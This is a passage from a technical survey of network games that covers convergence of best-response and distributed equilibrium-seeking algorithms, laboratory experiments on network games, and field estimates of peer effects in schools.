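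V is not a potential, because one agent's switch can increase what the others could save. This happens in a one-way ring of three agents with K = 1.5 and a_i = 1, where agent 1 responds to agent 3, agent 2 to agent 1, and agent 3 to agent 2. The game is strongly monotone with α = 0.25, and everyone plays 0.4 in equilibrium. If the agents start at zero and take turns, they play 1, 0, 1 in the first pass, 0, 1, 0 in the second, and 1, 0, 1 again in the third. Once the cycle has started, V alternates between ½ and 1. Parise and Ozdaglar's own example is the complete network of four agents in which one agent has K = −1.5 and the others have K = 0.5. Sequential and simultaneous play both oscillate in that game, although it is also strongly monotone.

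Small steps work here as well. Suppose each agent moves by −τ times its marginal cost and stops at the limits of its strategy set. Let L be the largest factor by which F can stretch a difference between two lists. One round multiplies the squared distance between any two lists by at most

1 − 2τα + τ²L²,

which is below 1 if τ < 2α/L². On the ring, L is 2.5 and the guaranteed limit is 0.08. The true limit near the equilibrium is 0.29, so someone who relies on the guarantee will move several times more slowly than necessary.

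When strategies are substitutes and the network is symmetric but sensitivities are unequal, F need not be strongly monotone. If the sensitivities are constant and positive, dividing each agent's cost by its K_i restores a potential, and continuous and sequential play converge. If the sensitivities vary with the strategies, Parise and Ozdaglar prove only that agents in continuous play return to the equilibrium after a small disturbance, assuming that no agent whose strategy is at a limit of its allowed range is indifferent about moving away from that limit.

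Best-response play can also indicate which of several equilibria to expect. The race between two competitors, for example, has three equilibria when γ is above 0.4866. At γ = 0.6, the slope of the best response at the equal equilibrium is −1.53. If one competitor does 0.1 more, the other wants to do 0.15 less, and the first then wants to do 0.23 more. Their efforts diverge until one leads and the other is discouraged. Parise and Ozdaglar find that the equal equilibrium is stable only up to γ = 0.4866 and the unequal ones are stable beyond it. Total effort at the stable equilibrium therefore rises with γ to 7.06 and then falls to 6 at γ = 1, whereas at the equal equilibrium it keeps rising.

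### Responding to a smoothed aggregate

Agents who take a partial step knowingly play something other than their best response. A planner can programme machines to do this, but self-interested agents may refuse. In 2015, Parise and colleagues proposed procedures in which agents always play a full best response, but to a slowly changing estimate of what their neighbours do.

Each agent needs its own cost and strategy set, its incoming weights and a starting reference r_i. It then repeats three steps:

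1. Play the best response to the reference, x_i = B_i(r_i).
2. Collect the neighbours' strategies and compute the aggregate z_i.
3. Replace the reference with (1 − λ)r_i + λz_i.

With λ = 1 the agent has no memory, and the procedure is simultaneous best-response play. With λ between 0 and 1, the agent remembers one reference from round to round. λ may also shrink over time, for example as 1/k in round k.

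The convergence theorem assumes quadratic costs, bounded convex strategy sets and incoming weights that sum to one. It also requires ‖G‖2 ≤ 1, which holds whenever the outgoing weights also sum to one, as they do on every symmetric network with such incoming weights. If each strategy is a single number, the theorem guarantees convergence for λ = 1 when every |K_i| is below 1, and for a fixed λ below 1 when every |K_i| is at most 1. If strategies are vectors, the corresponding condition is that a matrix built from each agent's own curvature and cross effects is positive definite for λ = 1, or positive semidefinite for λ below 1.

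Allowing |K_i| = 1 matters because it admits people with no attachment to their initial opinions, who copy the average of their neighbours. If three such people form a one-way ring with opinions 1, 0 and 0, then without memory the opinion 1 travels round the ring for ever. With λ = ½, the references go from (1, 0, 0) to (½, ½, 0), then (¼, ½, ¼), and each approaches ⅓.

The update is a contraction if every |K_i| is below 1, because best responses bring any two lists of references closer together and averaging with ‖G‖2 ≤ 1 does not move them further apart. At |K_i| = 1 the distance may stay the same, as when opinions rotate round the ring. Averaging the new point with the old one at each step prevents this cycling, and a standard fixed-point theorem then gives convergence to an equilibrium, though there may be several.

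If all agents have the same K, then near an equilibrium where everyone is active, smoothing the aggregate and taking partial steps multiply each pattern of errors by the same factor. Smoothing therefore has the same limit on its step and converges no faster, but it changes what agents must be willing to do.

Parise and colleagues simulated people who each held opinions on two topics, with a limit on how far the two opinions could differ. The networks were complete networks, one-way rings and small-world networks, which are rings with random shortcuts. They drew 50 populations in each case. The number of rounds until references changed by at most 0.00001 depended only mildly on population size, both for stubborn people without memory and for a half-and-half mixture of stubborn people and copiers with memory.

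### From neighbours to the population average

Agents who can talk only to their neighbours may still want to respond to the whole population, as households do when the electricity price depends on total demand. Parise and colleagues let them communicate several times between updates. In the first exchange, each agent averages its neighbours' strategies. In the second, it averages its neighbours' averages, and so on. After ν exchanges, the weight of agent j's strategy in agent i's average is the entry in row i and column j of G^ν.

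With repeated exchanges, the weight of each strategy in every agent's aggregate approaches 1/N, where N is the number of agents, if each agent's incoming weights and outgoing weights both sum to one and, after some number of exchanges, every agent's aggregate includes every strategy. In a triangle of three agents who each give their two neighbours a weight of ½, an agent's weight on its own strategy is 0 after one exchange, 0.5 after two and 0.334 after ten.

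For finite ν, the agents are playing a network game with the weights G^ν. Its solution is nearly an equilibrium of the game on the population average. For symmetric weights, let μ be the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of G other than the eigenvalue 1 that belongs to the common pattern. Parise and colleagues show that the most an agent can gain by switching alone is of the order

1/N + √N μ^ν.

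The first term remains no matter how often agents communicate, because they treat their reference as fixed and ignore their own share of the average. The second term arises because agents communicate only locally. If μ stays below 1 by a fixed margin as N grows, the number of exchanges needed for a given precision grows only with the logarithm of N.

Random regular networks with five neighbours each have μ close to 0.8. Such a network needs 31 exchanges to bring √N μ^ν down to 0.01 with 100 agents, 42 with 10,000 and 52 with a million. But each exchange sends a message in both directions along every link, so one update with 10,000 agents takes 42 × 50,000 messages, or about 2.1 million. A coordinator could instead collect one figure from each of the 10,000 agents and announce a single figure to all of them.

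Agents on poorly connected networks need far more exchanges to reach the same precision. If 100 agents on a ring each average their own figure with those of their two neighbours, μ is 0.9987 and they need about 5,250 exchanges. On a ring, the number grows roughly as N² log N, so the logarithmic rule holds only for well-connected networks.

Repeated exchange also lets Parise and colleagues handle substitutes of any strength on symmetric networks. The agents make half of the exchanges before they choose their strategies and half afterwards, and λ shrinks as 1/k. The proof uses this split. If the references change by a list d, the first half of the exchanges turns d into G^(ν/2)d, and substitutes respond in the direction opposite to G^(ν/2)d. Because G is symmetric, the second half turns this response into a change opposite to d itself. The gap between a reference and its update is therefore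 strongly monotone, so shrinking steps converge.

This version approximates the population average but does not solve the original network game. It needs an even number of exchanges, which on a symmetric network always return part of an agent's own strategy to that agent.

The simulations of electricity demand used this split version with five local units on a ring, a 24-hour horizon and 2, 10 or 50 exchanges per update. With even a few exchanges, it performed about as well as a central coordinator, and more exchanges reduced both the number of updates and what an agent could gain by deviating.

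In 2017, Parise and colleagues extended repeated exchange to general convex costs and to limits on the average, such as the capacity of a grid or a market. Each agent takes a small step against its marginal cost and keeps an estimate of a price for the shared limit. Neighbours exchange both strategies and prices ν times per update. If the game on the population average is strongly monotone and the shared limits satisfy a regularity condition, enough exchanges and a small enough step lead to an approximate equilibrium of any desired precision. The error has no leftover term in 1/N because agents include their own effect on the average in their marginal costs.

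### Estimating a common total while playing

Many exchanges per update are unnecessary if agents remember their estimates. Koshal, Nedić and Shanbhag (2016), in *Distributed Algorithms for Aggregative Games on Graphs*, study games in which costs depend on everyone's total and nobody can observe it. Each agent keeps a strategy x_i and an estimate v_i of the average, which starts at x_i. In every round it does three things:

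1. It replaces v_i with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' estimates.
2. It moves x_i a step α_k against its marginal cost, computed as if the total were N times its estimate, and stops at the edge of its strategy set.
3. It adds the change in x_i to v_i.

The third step keeps the average of the agents' estimates equal to the average of their strategies, even when individual estimates are wrong. This holds as long as the mixing weights into each agent sum to one, and so do the weights out of it. Suppose three agents on a line play 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, and their mixed estimates are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Both sets of numbers average 0.5. If the first agent now cuts its strategy by 0.1, it also cuts its estimate by 0.1, to 0.6, and both averages fall to 0.467.

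The links may change from round to round, as long as the links from any Q consecutive rounds together connect all agents. Koshal and colleagues assume bounded convex strategy sets and strict monotonicity, which is weaker than strong monotonicity. They prove convergence to the exact equilibrium if the step sizes sum to infinity but their squares have a finite sum, as with α_k = 1/(k + 1). In another version, one randomly chosen agent at a time contacts a neighbour, and only those two average their estimates and update their strategies.

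Koshal and colleagues prove no convergence rate for the strategies, and the rate they prove for the estimates is slow. When the network is connected in every round, their bound shrinks the initial disagreement by a factor of 1 − δ/(4N²) per round, where δ is the smallest weight. With N = 100 agents and δ = 0.2, this guarantees a thousandfold reduction only after 1.4 million rounds. The bound covers the worst case, and disagreement shrinks much faster on most networks.

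Convergence is slow with shrinking step sizes, even if every estimate is perfect. Suppose a step of size α_k multiplies the error by 1 − 0.5α_k. Reducing the error a thousandfold then takes about 320,000 rounds with α_k = 1/k, compared with 135 rounds with a constant step size of 0.1.

Constant steps are harder to justify, because the strategies keep changing while the estimates are still catching up. *Distributed equilibrium seeking in aggregative games* (Carnevale, Fabiani and colleagues, 2024) solves this by slowing the strategies. Each agent works out where a step against its marginal cost would take it, then moves only a fraction of the way there. The estimates would converge at a steady percentage per round if the strategies were fixed, as would the strategies if the estimates were exact. When the fraction is small enough, the two processes disturb each other so little that the distance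 to the equilibrium still shrinks exponentially, which engineers call a linear rate.

The faster rate requires stronger assumptions. The game must be strongly monotone, marginal costs must not change too abruptly, and the network must stay fixed, although links can run in one direction. The method also allows agents to contribute to the aggregate in different ways, as when cars charging at different points on a grid affect its voltage differently. The theorem shows that suitable steps exist but does not give a formula for how they depend on N.

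Carnevale and colleagues tested the method on 321 electric vehicles that schedule a day's charging on a model of a real Portuguese grid with 94 connection points. The strategies converged to the equilibrium. But each possible communication link existed with probability 0.7, so each vehicle received information from about 224 others on average. Estimates of the aggregate spread almost immediately on such a dense network, so the test is weak evidence about how the method performs when each agent has only a few contacts.

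All these methods require agents to share their strategies or figures computed from them, which makes privacy difficult to protect. Carnevale and colleagues note that an earlier variant of the method with shrinking steps protects this information by adding random noise to mask individual data (differential privacy), but its convergence proof covers only approximate equilibria.

Agents have less to estimate in a network game proper, because each agent's cost depends only on its neighbours' strategies. One exchange with those neighbours per round gives the agent the exact aggregate. The remaining difficulties are choosing the step size and the order in which agents move.

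## Tests with people and field data

Laboratory experimenters choose the network and the payoffs, so they know the equilibrium and can compare it with what people do. Researchers using field data must instead estimate the strength of neighbours' influence from behaviour that also has many other causes.

### Games with a single equilibrium

Gallo and Yan (2015), in *Efficiency and equilibrium in network games*, had 234 people play the linear-quadratic game with complements online. Every private benefit was 20, and people chose whole-number efforts from 0 to 100. The networks were a ring of nine, a wheel with a hub and eight rim positions, and two larger networks of 15 and 21 positions, each made up of two tightly linked groups joined by a single agent or a chain of three. The strength of influence was 0.1, or 1/6 on the largest network. Six sets of people played on each network for 40 rounds.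 Players changed positions at random every round and saw only their neighbours' efforts and their own points.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Relation between Network Centrality and Individual Choice*, Choi, Goyal and colleagues (2024) used the same payoffs for both complements and substitutes. Each network had 25 people, with private benefits of 10 and a strength of 0.1. One network had a core of five people all linked to one another, each also linked to four outer neighbours who had no other links. The other was random. Eight groups played each version for 40 rounds, again with changing positions, and saw everyone's choices and payoffs.

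Both games match the continuous model and comfortably satisfy the uniqueness conditions. Strength times the largest eigenvalue is between 0.2 and 0.71 on Gallo and Yan's networks, 0.48 on the core network and below 0.6 on the random one. The table compares the equilibrium with average effort in the last ten rounds. The averages for the core network follow from a regression that Choi and colleagues report.

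| Experiment | Position | Equilibrium | Average effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallo and Yan, ring | Any | 25 | 29.3 |
| Wheel | Hub | 44 | 51.0 |
| Wheel | Rim | 31 | 34.9 |
| 21 positions | Group member with an outer neighbour | 77 | 79.0 |
| 21 positions | Outer neighbour | 33 | 34.6 |
| 21 positions | Middle of the chain | 33 | 39.0 |
| Choi and colleagues, complements | Core | 25 | 21.3 |
| Complements | Outer | 12.5 | 12.9 |
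| Substitutes | Core | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Substitutes | Outer | 9.6 | 9.5 |

On the ring, people chose more effort than the equilibrium predicts. With complements, everyone gains if all do more, and the best common effort on the ring is 33. Average effort was 29.3, about halfway between the equilibrium and 33. This cooperation was weaker on the wheel and disappeared on the larger networks, where Gallo and Yan could not statistically distinguish average effort from the equilibrium in any position. That is limited evidence for the equilibrium, because with only six groups per network, even the gap of 7 at the hub of the wheel was not significant. Individual choices also varied a great deal, with a standard deviation of 24 in the position where the equilibrium is 77.

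Choi and colleagues found that effort rises with an agent's Bonacich centrality, but less steeply than the theory predicts. For each unit of difference in equilibrium effort between two positions, people's actual effort differed by only 0.65 to 0.88 units, depending on the game. Earnings were below the equilibrium level in three of the four games, so a wish to raise everyone's payoff does not explain the shallower slope.

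Slow learning does not explain it either, because simulated best-response play reaches the equilibrium within ten rounds. Choi and colleagues propose that people copy whoever earned the most in a similar position. With complements, if everyone on the core network is playing the equilibrium and one core agent reduces its effort slightly, its own payoff hardly changes, because it was at its maximum, but the other core agents earn less without its support. The agent who cut back now has the highest payoff in the core, so the others copy it. Effort stops falling at 21.2, where a further cut would reduce the agent's own payoff as much as it reduces each of the others', and the observed average was 21.3. With substitutes, the same process pushes core agents above the equilibrium, to 4.76.

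An additional treatment casts some doubt on this explanation. It hid other people's payoffs, so participants could not copy the highest earners, yet effort still rose too slowly with centrality in every game.

The two teams disagree about how much of the network people take into account. On the network of 21, the agent in the middle of the chain has two links and each outer neighbour has one. Their equilibrium efforts are the same, but people exerted more effort in the middle. Of those who explained their choices on the two larger networks, about two thirds said they went by the number of links, and nobody mentioned their neighbours' links. Gallo and Yan conclude that people respond to their number of links instead of their centrality. In a separate test on networks where more central agents do not always have more links, Choi and colleagues found that effort followed centrality. Their subjects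 saw everyone's choices, which may have made the network's indirect effects easier to learn.

### Local public goods

Rosenkranz and Weitzel (2011, *Network Structure and Strategic Investments*) tested the public-goods game in which a neighbour's contribution fully replaces one's own (K = 1, with every a_i equal to 1). The payoff is logarithmic instead of quadratic, but the best responses match those of the continuous model. The lowest eigenvalues of their networks lie between −1 and −2, so none meets the condition K|λmin| < 1, and every network has several equilibria.

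The experiment involved 300 people in Utrecht and covered all six connected networks of four agents. Groups and network positions stayed fixed for 20 rounds. Participants could contribute from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and everyone saw the whole group's contributions and payoffs.

After the first five rounds, only 2.4 per cent of decisions were part of an exact equilibrium of the whole group. Allowing errors of up to 0.1 raises this to 5.4 per cent. Random choices would produce an exact equilibrium 0.05 per cent of the time, so people did coordinate to some extent. They coordinated more often with their immediate neighbours. 17 per cent of contributions were exact best responses to their neighbours' contributions in the same round, and 31 per cent were close.

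Most people contributed an intermediate amount. On the star network, the centre gave 0.34 on average and the outer agents gave 0.56, whereas in the stable equilibrium the centre gives 0 and the outer agents give 1. Across all networks, profits were 12 per cent below those of the most profitable equilibrium.

Groups rarely settled on an equilibrium, but those that did settled on ones that are stable in theory. In five cases, a group stayed in the same exact equilibrium for at least three rounds. Four were on the star, with the outer agents contributing, and one was on the network missing only one link. In all five, every free-rider had at least two contributing neighbours, as stability requires when K = 1. No group reached the unstable equilibrium in which only the centre of the star contributes.

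### Choosing between two actions

Charness, Feri and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental Games on Networks*, report much more equilibrium play. Their three experiments, with 580 people in Innsbruck, used networks of five or 20 agents and lasted 40 rounds. Each agent was either active or inactive:

- With substitutes, a player received 100 if at least one person among the player and the player's neighbours was active. Being active cost 50.
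- With complements, an inactive player earned 50, and an active one earned 33.33 for each active neighbour.

These games resemble the continuous model but are not instances of it, because each player can choose only 0 or 1 and the strategy sets are therefore not convex. With complements, the payoff depends on the sum of the neighbours' actions but is linear in the player's own action, so the own curvature κ1 is zero and neither norm condition can hold. Establishing whether an equilibrium is unique requires checking the possible combinations of actions.

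On two of the five-person networks with complements, the only equilibrium is for nobody to be active, and 96 per cent of choices matched it when people knew the network. With substitutes there were several equilibria, but 87.6 per cent of choices fitted the same one. It had three active players, although two could have served everyone at a lower total cost. Charness and colleagues suggest that people preferred it because a mistake there hurts only the person who makes it.

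In other sessions, people knew only their own number of links and the probability of each network. Where the game had only one equilibrium under these conditions, 84 to 88 per cent of choices matched it.

The 87.6 per cent is not directly comparable with Rosenkranz and Weitzel's 2.4 per cent, because it counts individual choices, while the lower figure counts only decisions in groups where all four people were in equilibrium together. In the Innsbruck experiment, all five members of a group matched the equilibrium in 52.5 per cent of cases, about what one would expect if each matched it independently 87.6 per cent of the time. The number of options probably explains much of the remaining gap, since people who can choose only 0 or 1 cannot settle on 0.6.

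In *Network Effects on Strategic Interactions*, Zhang and Du studied games in which the incentive to take an action rises or falls with the number of neighbours who take it. They found that subjects did not follow the theoretical equilibrium, even with only two actions to choose from.

### Estimating influence among friends

To estimate δ, the strength of peer influence at school, researchers usually start from the best response with complements, x_i = a_i + δz_i, where x_i may be a pupil's grades. They split the private benefit a_i into the effects of the pupil's own characteristics, the friends' characteristics, the shared surroundings and an unexplained remainder.

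Comparing friends' grades does not give δ, because each friend influences the other. Suppose two friends influence each other with strength δ, and their private benefits are independent and have equal variance. Regressing one friend's grade on the other's gives a slope of 2δ/(1 + δ²). With δ = 0.2, the slope is 0.38, almost twice the true influence.

The same slope of 0.38 would appear without any influence between friends if their private benefits had a correlation of 0.38. This is the main objection to estimates of peer effects, because friends tend to have similar interests and families and often have the same teachers.

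One way around the problem is to use friends of friends. On the three-agent line with δ = 0.4, a subsidy to one end raises the middle agent's effort by 0.59 and the far agent's by 0.24. The second effect is δ times the first, because the subsidy reaches the far agent only through the middle one. Researchers can replace the subsidy with a characteristic of a friend's friend, such as their parents' education. This characteristic must not affect the pupil directly or be correlated with the pupil's own unmeasured traits. The method also requires data on who is friends with whom, because in a class where everyone is linked to everyone else, every friend's friend is also a friend.

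Such data are rare. The best-known source is the National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent Health, which recorded friendships among American pupils. *Peer effects identified through social networks. Evidence from Uruguayan schools* (2020) uses similar data from primary schools to estimate peer effects in test scores.

Calvó-Armengol, Patacchini and Zenou (2009), in *Peer Effects and Social Networks in Education*, used data on friendships among American pupils to test whether school performance rises with Bonacich centrality. They found that pupils whose centrality is one standard deviation higher perform better by a little over 7 per cent of a standard deviation. This effect is small and, on its own, would account for about 0.5 per cent of the variation in performance.

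Their measure requires the eigenvalue condition, δλmax(G) < 1, to hold in each friendship network. Whether an estimate of δ meets this condition depends on how the researcher sets the weights. If pupils respond to the sum of their friends' efforts, δ must be below 0.25 in any network where one pupil has 16 friends, but if they respond to the average, any δ below 1 meets the condition.

Calvó-Armengol and colleagues address the objection about similarity by controlling for pupils' observed characteristics and for unobserved factors common to everyone in a friendship network. These controls prevent the effect of a good school that raises all its pupils' grades from being mistaken for peer influence. But they do not account for unmeasured differences between pupils in the same network. If ambitious pupils get better grades and attract more friends, centrality will predict grades even when friends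 have no influence. Assigning peers at random would remove this problem, although people may respond less to assigned peers than to friends they chose.

The accuracy of δ matters even more for policies that target particular people. *Peer Effects and Social Networks in Education and Crime*, by Calvó-Armengol, Patacchini and Zenou, also applies the model to crime, and Lee, Liu and colleagues used a network model of delinquency to look for the key player. For two friends, the simple regression turns a true δ of 0.1 into an estimate of 0.2. In the eleven-player example of Ballester and colleagues, an error of that size would lead the planner to target the wrong person, because the key player at δ = 0.2 is not the key player at δ = 0.1.

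### Average effort and uniqueness

The average contribution can be close to an equilibrium that no group plays. On the ring of four in Rosenkranz and Weitzel's experiment, in one equilibrium everyone contributes a third, and the average contribution was 0.36. Yet no group reached that equilibrium, even allowing for errors of 0.1.

Comparing the efforts that separate groups settle on is more informative. On the core network of Choi and colleagues, position alone accounts for 92 to 99 per cent of the variation in the groups' average efforts. The groups therefore settled on similar efforts at each position, as one would expect if the game has a single resting point, but when efforts were complements this point was clearly not the Nash equilibrium. A uniqueness theorem rules out only other Nash equilibria, so people who imitate one another might still settle elsewhere.

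Charness and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of several equilibria. With complements, inactivity is the only equilibrium on two of the networks, but adding a suitable link to either one creates a triangle of three agents and a second equilibrium in which those three are active. Four sets of ten people played this game. In the last ten rounds, agents in the triangle were active 84 per cent of the time in three of the sets and 11 per cent of the time in the fourth. The network and payoffs were the same, so the difference must come from the people and the history of play.

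Field data cannot provide this kind of comparison, because each friendship network is observed in only one state. The usual estimates also assume a unique equilibrium when they use the formula x = (I − δG)⁻¹a. If a network had several equilibria, the effect of which one people reached would appear in the estimates as an unexplained difference in private benefits.

None of these four laboratory studies varied the strength of influence across the uniqueness threshold on a fixed network. The three-agent line with private benefits (0.9, 1.3, 0.9) would allow such a test. At K = 0.6, the only equilibrium is about (0.43, 0.79, 0.43). At K = 0.8, groups should split between the two stable equilibria, (0.9, 0, 0.9) and (0, 1.3, 0). If they split evenly, average efforts would be (0.45, 0.65, 0.45), close to those at K = 0.6, so the experimenter would have to look at each group separately to see the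 difference.
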